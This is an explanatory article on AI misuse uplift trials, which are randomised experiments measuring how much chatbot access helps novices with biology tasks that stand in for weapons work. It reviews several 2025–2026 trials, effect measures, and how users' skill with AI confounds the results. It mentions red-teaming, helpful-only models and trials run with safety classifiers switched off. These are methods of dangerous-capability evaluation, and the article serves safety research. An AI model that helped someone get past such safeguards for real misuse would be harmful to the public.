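# What participants in AI misuse uplift trials are given, and how their skill with AI shapes the result

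## What is an uplift trial, and what must be decided about its AI group?

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI model improves people's performance at a task. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups. The AI group uses the model and usually the internet, while the control group does the same task with the internet alone. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results. In misuse research, the task stands in for part of a harmful project, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. The models tested are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

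The design comes from medicine, where it is called a randomised controlled trial, and has been used on AI for only a few years. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 studies, which had a median size of 110 participants. Seven of the studies dealt in some way with worst-case misuse. The term "uplift" is still used loosely. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the UK's AI safety institute links uplift studies to harmful tasks by bad actors, while OpenAI has used "uplift" for the gain of one model version over another, which describes models, not people. Paskov and colleagues also call the name a misnomer because it implies an improvement that a trial may not find.

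### Why test people as well as models

Developers routinely test new models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Benchmarks are cheap to run, and anyone can rerun them on the next model. In biology, scores are now so high that they are hard to interpret. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, covers troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) notes that expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions from their own speciality. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), a post by Claude's developer, Anthropic, reports that Claude went from below the expert score to comfortably above it within a year. Ho and Berg consider a poor score on such a test good evidence that a model adds little risk, but they find a high score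 ambiguous.

A model's benchmark score can overstate or understate how much the model would help a person. It can overstate the help because an expert wrote the questions, using the right vocabulary and including the facts that matter. Someone halfway through a failing procedure has to notice that it is failing, work out what to ask, judge the reply and then carry out the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) suggests that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know which follow-up question to ask. The score can also understate the help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person can talk to several models for hours and refine a plan as they go, which a single question and answer cannot capture. Nobody can tell from the score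 alone which of the two errors is larger.

Red-teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous output from a model, does involve people. But Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that it stops once the harmful text appears, and that reports rarely compare the text with what the same tester could have found through a web search. A model that recites a public textbook can produce an alarming transcript and almost no uplift, a problem that a trial addresses with its control group.

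### A trial from recruitment to scoring

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot helps people build a crystal radio, a simple receiver that runs without a battery. They advertise locally and accept 200 adults who have never built a circuit. These people are novices, meaning they have little or no experience in the subject of the task. Each trial must decide who counts as a novice. Hong and colleagues admitted people with at most two weeks of hands-on work in the relevant laboratory techniques. Zhang and colleagues relied on participants' own accounts of their backgrounds, and some of their biology novices had experience testing language models. A novice at the task may be quite expert with AI, or the reverse.

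The researchers next give all 200 people a short electronics quiz and ask how they use chatbots. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends collecting such data before the random draw, because people who already know their group may answer differently. The draw then puts 100 people in each group, which is enough for chance to spread practical skill, patience and experience fairly evenly between the groups.

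Each participant gets a bench, a box of parts that includes some useless ones, ten hours spread over a week, and the goal of receiving a named station clearly for one minute, but no instructions. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues similarly gave participants goals but no protocols, and its stock list included irrelevant materials. Everyone uses the same kind of laptop, but on the control group's laptops the researchers block chatbots and the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. If control participants use a model anyway, the gap between the groups shrinks and the trial understates the uplift. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that this is a much bigger worry than in a drug trial, where patients in the control group probably cannot get the drug.

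At the end, a research assistant collects the radios, replaces names with codes and mixes the two groups' work together. A judge then tests them all without knowing which group each came from. The participants do know whether they had a chatbot, and no placebo can hide this from them, so their expectations of it may change how hard they try.

The main analysis counts each person in the group they were randomly assigned to, even someone in the AI group who never opened the chatbot. The trial therefore measures the effect of having access to the chatbot. If many people ignore it, the effect of using it could be much larger than the measured effect.

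Vaccaro and colleagues want another condition in which the model does the task alone. This would show whether participants contributed anything or simply passed on the model's answer. It is easy to arrange for a written task but hard for a hands-on task, such as one involving a radio.

Unlike in the radio example, researchers running a misuse trial cannot ask volunteers to do the thing they are worried about, so they substitute a harmless task that calls for similar skills. A laboratory trial may, for instance, have participants make a benign agent in place of a dangerous one. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting AI evaluations, that the substitute may simulate the real path imperfectly. According to Ho and Berg, a trial will overstate uplift if the task is too simple or if the researchers supply equipment that an attacker would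 struggle to get, and it will understate uplift if a real attacker would have more time and determination than a paid volunteer.

### How to state the result

Suppose 30 of the 100 people in the AI group build a working radio, compared with 20 of the 100 in the control group. Researchers can express this result in three ways, which give quite different numbers.

- The percentage-point difference subtracts one success rate from the other: 30% − 20% = 10 points. Out of every hundred people with access, about ten more succeed.
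- The risk ratio divides the rates: 30% ÷ 20% = 1.5. People in the AI group were one and a half times as likely to succeed. ("Risk" is a medical habit and means only the probability of the outcome.)
- The odds ratio compares odds, which are successes divided by failures. The AI group's odds are 30/70, or 0.43, and the control group's are 20/80, or 0.25. The odds ratio is 0.43 ÷ 0.25, about 1.7.

The last figure is an odds ratio, so it does not mean "1.7 times as likely", though this is a common misreading. An odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when success is rare. If 3 of 100 people succeed in one group and 2 of 100 in the other, the risk ratio is 1.5 and the odds ratio is 1.52. If 90 and 60 succeed, the risk ratio is still 1.5, but the odds ratio is 6. Hong and colleagues use risk ratios for completed tasks and odds ratios for progress through the steps, so the two sets of results should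 not be compared directly.

Vaccaro and colleagues favour the ratio of the two groups' performance as the main measure because it can be compared across tasks with different scoring. When the control group scores zero, the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a warning that the model has made a new capability possible. In a small trial, though, one lucky success in the AI group would trigger this warning if the control group had none.

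Ratios also have a ceiling. Ho and Berg noticed that Anthropic had set a threshold of five times the internet group's performance in a trial where that group's baseline was 25%, which would require a score of 125%. If scores stop at 100%, a perfect result gives a ratio of 4, and no model could reach the threshold. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4, which on the same assumption is about halfway between no effect (a ratio of 1) and the maximum.

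Researchers need to report the uncertainty of whichever measure they choose. For the radio trial, the usual 95% confidence interval on the difference runs from about 2 points in the control group's favour to 22 points in the AI group's favour. So even with 200 people and 50% more successes in the AI group, the data are compatible with no uplift.

Researchers disagree about how much proof to require. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a strict threshold for new claims of an effect, a p-value below 0.005, to limit false positives in a young field. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the model made no difference.) Vaccaro and colleagues think a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, so they want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. Their priority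 seems better for decisions about releasing a model, because a small trial with a strict threshold will yield "no significant uplift" almost regardless of what the model can do.

### What the AI group receives

So far we have said only that the radio trial's AI group has "a chatbot", which leaves most of the set-up undecided. The set-up is everything this group receives, including time and teaching. Several of the choices about it need their own terms.

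Developers train most public models to decline harmful requests, which is called refusal training. Many also run a safety classifier, a separate system that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, monitor both in real time. A safeguarded model has the protections that the public encounters. A helpful-only model has been trained to follow instructions but has not had refusal training. Some models fall between the two. Hong and colleagues gave participants models with the safety classifiers turned off, which does not by itself undo refusal training.

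Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do through prompts, tools and follow-up questions. Part of it may come from scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools, a memory or a fixed sequence of steps. The rest depends on the user's AI proficiency, which is their skill at getting correct and useful help from a model and at judging its answers.

| Decision | How it can raise or lower the measured uplift |
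|---|---|
| Model version | A more capable model can raise it; an older one may understate what the public can already use. |
| Safeguards | Refusals and blocked answers can lower it; a helpful-only model removes that obstacle. |
| Web access | The web lets the AI group check the model's answers, which can raise it; a control group without the web makes any model look better. |
| Number of models | Several models let people catch one model's errors with another, but conflicting answers can cost them time. |
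| Agent tools | A model that can search, run code or carry out steps by itself can raise it, unless people accept faulty work unchecked. |
| Interface | A clumsy interface, or one that cannot take photographs, can lower it. |
| Training | Lessons in prompting and checking can raise it if people would otherwise have used the model badly. |
| Hours of use | Longer use lets people learn the model's habits and can raise it, though the control group also gains time to catch up. |

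The interface can also distort the comparison. If the AI group's software is more pleasant to use, part of the gap between the groups comes from the software rather than the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore calls for the same layout in both groups, with the AI features disabled for the control group. In physical work, problems can also arise away from the screen. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) identifies the interaction between AI, people and equipment as a likely point where the AI's help fails.

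The set-up can also change before or during a trial. A cybersecurity practitioner told Paskov and colleagues about a model that began to refuse more often, under the same name, while the practitioner's team was still designing its experiment. The team could no longer get the earlier version. The eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues deliberately added new models as developers released them. It therefore measured the effect of access to one summer's leading models, which is reasonable to measure but differs from the effect of any single model.

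Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers deliberately vary such conditions where they can. But researchers can vary only a few, because eight decisions with only two options each make 256 combinations, and every combination would need its own participants. A trial therefore measures the uplift of one set-up for one group of people.

That measured benefit is the realised uplift, which is what the participants obtained from the model. The available uplift is what a highly skilled user could obtain from the same model. The radio trial measured a realised uplift of 10 percentage points but did not measure the available uplift. One practitioner complained to Paskov and colleagues about a similar confusion between how well people use AI now and how well they would do with a released model a few years later, once they had become much better at using it.

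## What have trials with novices given their AI groups, and what did they find?

Four trials published in 2025 and early 2026 tested people with little or no experience in biology. The two that had participants work at a laboratory bench found small or uncertain gains from AI, and the two that used written or computer tasks found large ones. Chatbots may help novices much more with written and computer tasks than with bench work, but the four AI groups also received very different things, which could explain some of the difference in results.

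### Trials at the laboratory bench

The largest of the four trials, by Hong and colleagues, ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It had 153 participants, 77 in the AI group and 76 in the control group, and offered each one 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all. Most were undergraduates. The participants were beginners at laboratory work, but half came from biological subjects and about a third from other sciences, engineering or mathematics.

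The trial set five tasks that together resemble the steps a laboratory takes to make a virus from its genetic sequence, using only low-risk materials. Participants first had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately with a pipette. They then had to keep human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assemble pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and produce a virus that causes no disease and cannot replicate by itself. Finally, they had to measure a quantity of RNA. The researchers called cell culture, cloning and virus production the core sequence, and before the trial began they chose completing all three as the main outcome.

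Participants worked alone and could try each task as often as they liked. They could work on several tasks in parallel, but they had to succeed at cell culture before starting virus production, and the RNA task opened only in session 23. The researchers forbade study at home, blocked email and messaging, and let participants read online forums but not post questions.

The AI group had the same internet access as the other group, plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with safety classifiers turned off. Participants could switch between models, use several at once and upload photographs of their work. OpenAI's models generated about 42% of the text, Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%. GPT-5 became available around the sixth week and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the end, so the results mostly reflect models available in June. All participants took a four-hour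 course on using AI before they were randomly assigned to a group.

Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the control group (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI access greatly lowering or greatly raising the chance of success. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the rates for each task in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* The AI group did better at pipetting (82% against 78%), virus production (18% against 12%) and RNA measurement (10% against 7%), and slightly worse at cloning (16% against 18%). The widest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the control group succeeded. None of these differences was statistically significant in the main analysis.

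There is still fairly good evidence that AI gave some benefit in cell culture. The AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded against 62.5% of the control group, which is significant by the usual standard (p = 0.025). Excluding absentees could bias this comparison if the chatbot influenced who stayed, but there is no obvious sign of that, since 13 people were excluded from one group and 12 from the other. A more serious concern is that Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes it more likely that one good result arose by chance.

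The researchers also divided four of the tasks (all but pipetting) into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them, all but the final step of cloning. These 22 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has also passed the first three, so a group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead at later steps. The pattern still fits a chatbot that helps people begin a procedure and get some way into it.

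#### Where the figure of 1.42 comes from

Because so few people completed the core sequence, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together after the trial. The model estimates an effect for each task but assumes that the tasks are related, so results from the other tasks influence the estimate for a task with few successes. For the core sequence, it gives a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model's assumptions hold. The raw ratio was 0.79, so using information from the other tasks changed an apparent small loss into an apparent gain.

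The researchers then used the model to predict the effect on a "typical" task, meaning a new task of the same general kind, which no participant performed. The predicted risk ratio is 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62), which the paper's abstract rounds to a 1.4-fold increase. The estimated probability of any benefit is about 86%.

The 1.42 figure is more trustworthy if the five tasks are alike, and the participants' chats give some reason to doubt that they are. Models supplied usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials for cloning. If chatbots are good at one and bad at the other, an average over both doesn't describe either very well. The figure seems a fair summary of a modest, uncertain benefit across mixed laboratory work, but a poor guide to any one procedure.

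#### What people had expected

In a companion study, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) forecast that 27.0% of participants with AI and 12.0% of those without it would complete the core sequence. When the research team planned the trial, it assumed even higher rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without.

The forecasters overestimated how well both groups would do, and how wrong they were about the effect of AI depends on the measure. They expected the AI group to lead by 15 percentage points. That is well outside the confidence interval on the observed difference, which runs from about 10 points in the control group's favour to 7 points in the AI group's favour. But their forecast also implies a risk ratio of 27 ÷ 12 = 2.25, which is within the interval on the observed ratio, since that interval extends to 2.62. The trial is therefore strong evidence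 against the large absolute gain they predicted, but it does not rule out that AI doubles a very small chance of success.

This results from the low success rates. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with the control group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2. An effect of that size would have raised the success rate to about 12%.

#### The Los Alamos pilot

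The second bench trial was much smaller. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a trial with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Researchers randomly assigned five of them to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five to use only the internet. Over three days, each person had to make ordinary laboratory bacteria produce proinsulin, the substance from which the body makes insulin. Anyone who failed could try once more.

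Researchers encouraged the AI group to use the "deep research" mode, in which the model searches many web pages and writes a report. They had first tried a version of ChatGPT that could see through a camera and talk, expecting beginners to prefer spoken instructions. Volunteers found it distracting and went back to reading text. It also repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The text version seemed to fix this, although participants complained that o1's long answers slowed them down.

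On the first attempt, three of the five people in the AI group finished all three days, compared with one of five in the control group. After two attempts, four people in the AI group and three in the control group had finished. When the researchers analysed the samples, they confirmed proinsulin for only three people in the AI group and two in the control group.

These numbers are too small to tell how large the effect is. If AI made no difference and four of ten people would have finished on the first attempt anyway, random assignment would put at least three of those four in the AI group about 26% of the time. For the confirmed product, the corresponding figure is 50%.

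When participants in either group got stuck, an expert offered help, which could include help with writing another prompt. The trial therefore compared using AI with using the internet when both groups had an expert available. The expert may have narrowed the gap between the groups by helping control participants who would otherwise have failed, or widened it by making the AI group better at using the chatbot.

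*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* acknowledges its lack of statistical power and argues that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for uplift studies because people differ so much in aptitude and motivation. It recommends closely observing where people go wrong. The red-button episode supports this approach, since a success rate alone would have hidden it. But developers and governments usually need to know whether access to the model makes success more likely, and observing ten people cannot show that.

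### Trials on written and computer tasks

Zhang and colleagues ran their trial entirely on screen. They gave people eight sets of difficult biology problems, most of which are normally used to test AI models. The problems included multiple-choice questions about failed experiments, questions requiring short written answers, and programming tasks.

The trial used two designs because it had two kinds of participants. Ten people, mostly with degrees in subjects such as English, film and sociology, worked through the written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. This within-subject design compares each person with themselves, so differences in ability largely cancel out. The other 47 participants had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They did the longer computer tasks, typically one each, either with AI or without it. This is a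 between-subject design, as in the laboratory trials.

The within-subject design gets many answers from few people. By the researchers' schedule, the written sets came to nearly 400 attempts, or about 40 per person. That helps average out differences in question difficulty, but there are still only ten participants, so two who happened to be unusually good with chatbots would affect a large part of the result. Learning can also carry over between conditions, since someone who picks up virology vocabulary from a chatbot still knows it when later working without one. That would raise scores in the control condition and make the uplift look smaller.

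People in the AI condition used a single tool that connected them to public models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 was added halfway through, but only 11% of participants used it. They could also request one report an hour from Gemini Deep Research, a system that searches the web and writes long reports. The models had their normal safeguards, but most participants reported that these caused little trouble. Zhang and colleagues describe no course in using AI, but some participants had tested models or written prompts before.

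#### Why 4.16 does not mean fourfold accuracy

Participants did better with AI on seven of the eight problem sets. The paper's headline figure is that they were "4.16× more accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this appears to be an odds ratio rather than a ratio of accuracies. The paper labels the interval as one for an odds ratio, and it reports that adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. A 4.16-fold increase from 5% would have brought accuracy to 20.8%.

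Treating 4.16 as an odds ratio makes the numbers fit:

- An accuracy of 5% means 5 right answers for every 95 wrong ones, so the odds are 5 ÷ 95 = 0.053.
- Multiplying by 4.16 gives new odds of 0.219.
- Odds of 0.219 correspond to an accuracy of 0.219 ÷ 1.219, or about 18%.

Accuracy therefore rose by a factor of roughly 3.5. That is still a big effect, and the wrong reading overstates it only moderately because accuracy was so low.

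The choice of measure also changes which problem set shows the most uplift. The average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and from 10.4% to 41.3% on a similar test about human pathogens. Scores on the pathogen test gained more percentage points (31 against 23), but scores on the virology test rose by a larger factor (5.4 against 4.0).

#### Time limits and the comparison with experts

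The trial's time limits were an hour and a half for most of the written questions, 13 hours for one long virology exercise, and between four and six hours for the rest of the tasks.

The 13-hour exercise is also the one where AI did not help. The AI group scored 53.4% and the control group 58.2%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper. Finding that paper might have been the hardest part for a beginner, and a chatbot could have helped with it. Once they had the paper, participants mainly had to read carefully. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the researchers also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions.

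Novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the trial's four problem sets that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices averaged 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90, and some experts would surely have done better with more time. The comparison shows that novices with AI can match experts who have much less time, but it does not show that they have reached the experts' level. On several problem sets, the models alone scored higher than the people using them.

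#### Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4

The remaining trial was part of Anthropic's decision about how to release a model. The company's *System Card* (2025), the safety report for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, includes a "bioweapons acquisition uplift trial" among its tests of biological risk. The trial was a planning exercise and required no laboratory work.

The ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4, mentioned earlier, and the internet group's baseline of 25% imply an average score of about 63% for the group with the model. This ratio compares scores, whereas the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues compared the proportions of people who completed a task. A plan that earns 63% of the marks does not have a 63% chance of working, since a single serious mistake could make the whole project fail.

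Anthropic based its decision about protections for Claude Opus 4 on this trial, automated tests, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help, and assessments by outside organisations. It tested several versions of each model, including helpful-only ones, and gave its decision-makers every score from every version. It concluded that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stricter protections, and released the model with them as a precaution. A rough result that tends to overstate the danger can be useful for a precautionary decision like this, even if it would be a poor estimate of how much ordinary people benefit.

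Zhang and colleagues count the uplift in this trial among the reasons for the stricter protections. They see two weaknesses in the company trials and other earlier work. The trials typically test one model at a time, although a real user could consult several, and earlier uplift studies often had very few participants, such as 8 to 10. In a group of eight, one person who scores 90% instead of 50% raises the average by five percentage points.

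### Can the set-ups explain the different results?

The table compares the three trials published as standalone studies. Anthropic's planning trial is most similar to the one in the last column, because neither involved bench work.

| | Hong and colleagues | *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Five laboratory tasks, three of them forming the core sequence | One laboratory procedure with harmless bacteria | Eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks |
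| Participants | 153, mostly science undergraduates | 10 employees with no biology laboratory experience | 57: 10 mostly from non-science subjects, 47 with technical backgrounds |
| Models | Leading models from three developers | ChatGPT o1 | Several public models from the same three developers |
| Safeguards | Safety classifiers off | No change reported | Normal public safeguards |
| Other tools | Web, photograph uploads | Web, deep research mode | Web, Gemini Deep Research |
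| Training and help | Four-hour AI course for both groups | Expert help for both groups when stuck | No course reported; some had tested models before |
| Time | Up to 156 hours over eight weeks | Three days per attempt, two attempts | 1.5 to 13 hours per task |
| Outcome, AI group against control group | Core sequence 5.2% against 6.6%; cell culture 68.8% against 55.3% | Product confirmed for 3 of 5 against 2 of 5 | Adjusted accuracy over 17% against about 5% |

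The results of the two larger trials differ partly because 1.42 is a risk ratio and 4.16 is an odds ratio. Expressed as odds ratios, the cell culture result is about 1.8 and the core sequence result is about 0.8. Both are still far below 4.16, so a real difference remains.

The models probably don't explain the difference in effect between the two trials, because both offered o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Differences in safeguards and training should, if anything, have made the uplift larger in the laboratory trial, where participants had classifiers turned off and were given a course in using AI, but that trial found the smaller effect.

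That leaves the kind of task as the obvious explanation. Active Site compares doing well on a knowledge test to memorising a driver's manual, which does not make someone a good driver. Both groups in its trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot, which makes sense if they needed to watch someone skilled do the work. Zhang and colleagues are more worried, and argue that AI may be lowering the barrier of expertise and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people find hard to write down. Their evidence on tacit knowledge is weak, since nobody in their trial did any hands-on work, and they acknowledge that the effect in a real laboratory remains an open question.

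Besides the kind of task, the trials differed in how much time participants had and what they had studied. The laboratory participants had eight weeks to learn from videos and their own mistakes, and half of them came from biological subjects. A control group like that can make a lot of progress without AI, as it did in cell culture. A literature graduate with 90 minutes to diagnose a failed virology experiment has almost no relevant knowledge and little time to acquire it, so a chatbot can help much more. If the same graduate had eight weeks to study the question, the gap between people with and without AI might narrow considerably, even with the same model and task.

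Comparisons within a single trial are more informative here because they hold more of the set-up constant. In the laboratory trial, the same people with the same chatbots were ahead of the control group in cell culture but slightly behind in cloning, which suggests that uplift differs between laboratory tasks. In the written trial, the advantage of AI disappeared on the exercise where everyone received the key paper, though that exercise was also done entirely on a screen. The tasks in each trial also differed in difficulty and timing, so these comparisons can't isolate the cause. They do suggest that results could change substantially without a switch from written to laboratory work.

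No trial gave comparable people the same models and the same amount of time for both a written task and its physical counterpart. The two larger trials differed in task, time allowed, participants' background, safeguards and training, so the difference in uplift cannot be attributed to any one of these.

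## What does a measured effect mean when participants differ in skill with AI?

The trials also differed in how good the participants were at using AI, which the designers only partly controlled. Two trials with the same task, model, tools and hours can give different results because one recruited better AI users. Both results may be correct, but the difference between them is then not evidence about the model.

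### What a trial averages over

The uplift among people with a given level of AI proficiency can be written as U(m, s, c, t), in percentage points, where m is the model, s is that level of proficiency, t is the time they have and c is the rest of the set-up. Researchers choose m, c and t but have less control over s, which depends on who answers the recruitment advertisement and what those people already know about chatbots.

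A trial's result is an average of U over the people in it. If a share p of the participants are skilled users and the rest are unskilled, then

average uplift = p × U(skilled) + (1 − p) × U(unskilled).

With more levels of skill, the sum has one term for each level. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, makes the same point in a February 2026 post for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He writes that such trials measure the combination of a model's maximum capability and the participants' ability to use it.

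If U changes with s, skill is an effect modifier, a trait that changes the size of the treatment's effect. Other traits help people succeed without changing what AI adds. In the cell culture task, Hong and colleagues found that higher scores on a nonverbal reasoning test were associated with higher odds of success in the control group (odds ratio 1.95) and, less certainly, in the AI group (1.84). The ratios are close, so reasoning seems to have helped both groups about equally.

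*A counterfactual approach to bias and effect modification* points out that whether a trait counts as an effect modifier can depend on the choice of effect measure. If AI raises success from 10% to 20% among weak reasoners and from 30% to 40% among strong ones, both groups gain 10 percentage points, so reasoning ability doesn't modify the risk difference. But the risk ratio is 2 for the weak reasoners and 1.33 for the strong ones, so reasoning ability does modify the ratio.

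### What random assignment protects against

A confounder is something that influences the outcome and also differs systematically between the groups, so its effect gets mixed up with the treatment's. If people could choose their own group, keen chatbot users would probably choose the chatbot. They might also be more comfortable with computers, in which case the AI group would do better even if the chatbot were useless. Random assignment doesn't depend on skill, so skilled users are equally likely to end up in either group.

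The balance is only approximate. If 40 of the 200 people in the radio trial are skilled, about 95% of draws will put between 15 and 25 of them in the AI group. The confidence interval already allows for this chance imbalance, but it is a bigger problem in very small trials. If two of the ten volunteers in the Los Alamos pilot had been skilled with chatbots, there would have been a 44% chance of both being assigned to the same group. Paskov and colleagues warn that uneven AI skill can act as a confounder within a trial, and their warning matters most for groups as small as these, with five people each.

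Researchers can reduce the risk by measuring AI proficiency first and then randomizing participants separately within each proficiency level. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends this for trials with fewer than 500 participants. Hong and colleagues randomized separately for the morning and afternoon sessions because laboratory space was limited, but not by AI proficiency.

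Random assignment doesn't protect against differences that researchers introduce afterwards. If they teach only the AI group to write prompts, the result is the combined effect of the chatbot and the lessons. That may be worth knowing, since some users do get both. Hong and colleagues avoided mixing the two by giving everyone the same course before random assignment, and some of the experts interviewed by McCaslin and colleagues favour training both groups for similar reasons. Such a course keeps the comparison fair as long as it teaches nothing about the subject of the task. It may still change the size of the result, because the AI group starts with more skill in using AI than it would otherwise have had.

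### How the same model can give two results

Suppose skilled users in the radio trial gain 30 percentage points from the chatbot and unskilled users gain 3. If 20% of the participants are skilled, the average uplift is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 3 = 8.4 points. A year later, another team repeats the trial with the same chatbot. By then more people use chatbots at work, and 60% of the recruits are skilled. The average is now 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 3 = 19.2 points.

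The measured uplift has more than doubled, although the model is unchanged. Each figure is correct for the people who took part, because randomization worked within both trials. But nobody randomly assigned people to one trial or the other, so skill confounds any comparison between them. In practice, the second team would probably use a newer model, and people could then easily credit its developer with the whole increase.

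The opposite mistake is also possible. In the last row of this table, a better model helps everyone more, but the trial happens to recruit fewer skilled users.

| Trial | Gain of skilled users | Gain of unskilled users | Share skilled | Average uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 30 points | 3 points | 20% | 8.4 points |
| Same model, more skilled recruits | 30 points | 3 points | 60% | 19.2 points |
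| Better model, fewer skilled recruits | 40 points | 5 points | 10% | 8.5 points |

With 20% skilled participants, as in the first trial, the better model would have raised the average effect by 3.6 points, to 12. The change in recruits lowered it by 3.5 points, so the two trials' averages are almost the same.

Epidemiologists make a similar correction when they apply a drug trial to a new population. They weight the effect for each kind of patient by how common such patients are in that population. Lund and Matthews (2024), in *Identifying target populations to align with decision-makers’ needs*, explain that a trial's average will be wrong for another population if a trait that modifies the effect is more common in one population than in the other. The correction works only if everyone in the new population resembles people who could have been in the trial. If a trial recruited no skilled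 AI users, reweighting cannot show what skilled users would gain.

Even when a trial includes skilled users, it may have too few to measure their gain precisely. In the first trial in the table, with 100 people in each group, only 20 per group are skilled. If 20% of people succeed without the chatbot whatever their skill, the 95% confidence interval on the skilled users' 30-point gain runs from about 2 to 58 points. The 27-point difference between the skilled and unskilled users' gains would not be statistically significant, although one gain is ten times the other.

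*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a rule of thumb that testing for such a gap takes about four times as many participants as testing the average effect. When the sample is split in half, each half's estimate has twice the variance of the full sample's. Subtracting one estimate from the other adds their variances, so the variance of the gap is four times that of the average effect.

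Hong and colleagues tested whether earlier experience with AI affected how much AI helped participants with cell culture, and found no significant effect (p = 0.12). With 153 participants, that is weak evidence that experience makes no difference. Experience is also a rough proxy for proficiency, since someone can use a chatbot every day and use it badly.

### Comparing trials across years

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* includes a table of uplift studies that had different tasks and participants and did not all measure uplift in the same way, so the apparent rise in their results may not reflect a real trend. OpenAI's 2024 trial, with 50 experts and 50 students using GPT-4, found at most mild uplift. The 2025 figure for Claude Opus 4 is 2.53, and the 2026 figure from Zhang and colleagues is 4.16. It is safer to compare Claude Opus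 4 with Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 1.70 in Anthropic's testing, provided that similar people used the two models.

Future trials will have the same difficulty. Righetti would like a large trial about every six months, and thinks the 2025 laboratory trial will make later results, such as an uplift of 15 percentage points, easier to interpret because it established how well novices do. That seems right for the control group's success rate, which had been a major point of disagreement. The uplift is harder to compare, because later participants will have had longer to get used to chatbots. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that growing familiarity with language models would change how even the same group performed six months later.

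The best safeguard is to randomly assign some of the new participants to the old model, so that people with the same mix of skill test both models. This is possible only if the old model is still available. Righetti considers it straightforward to add another model once a trial has recruited its participants, although each extra group leaves fewer people in the others.

Researchers could instead recruit the same kind of people each time, but they would have to match them on skill with AI. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes a study in which Riedl and Weidmann estimated how well people solved problems alone and with AI, and found that the two abilities were statistically distinct. Novices in two trials could therefore have identical scores on a biology test and still differ in how well they use a chatbot.

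Where participants are recruited may also matter. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI, crowdworkers (people paid to do small jobs online) tended to benefit less from AI than other participants. A research team that switched from crowdworkers to students might therefore measure more uplift because of the switch alone. Differences in AI skill could explain why crowdworkers benefited less, but they may also have had different tasks or less reason to try hard.

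### Why a null result is ambiguous

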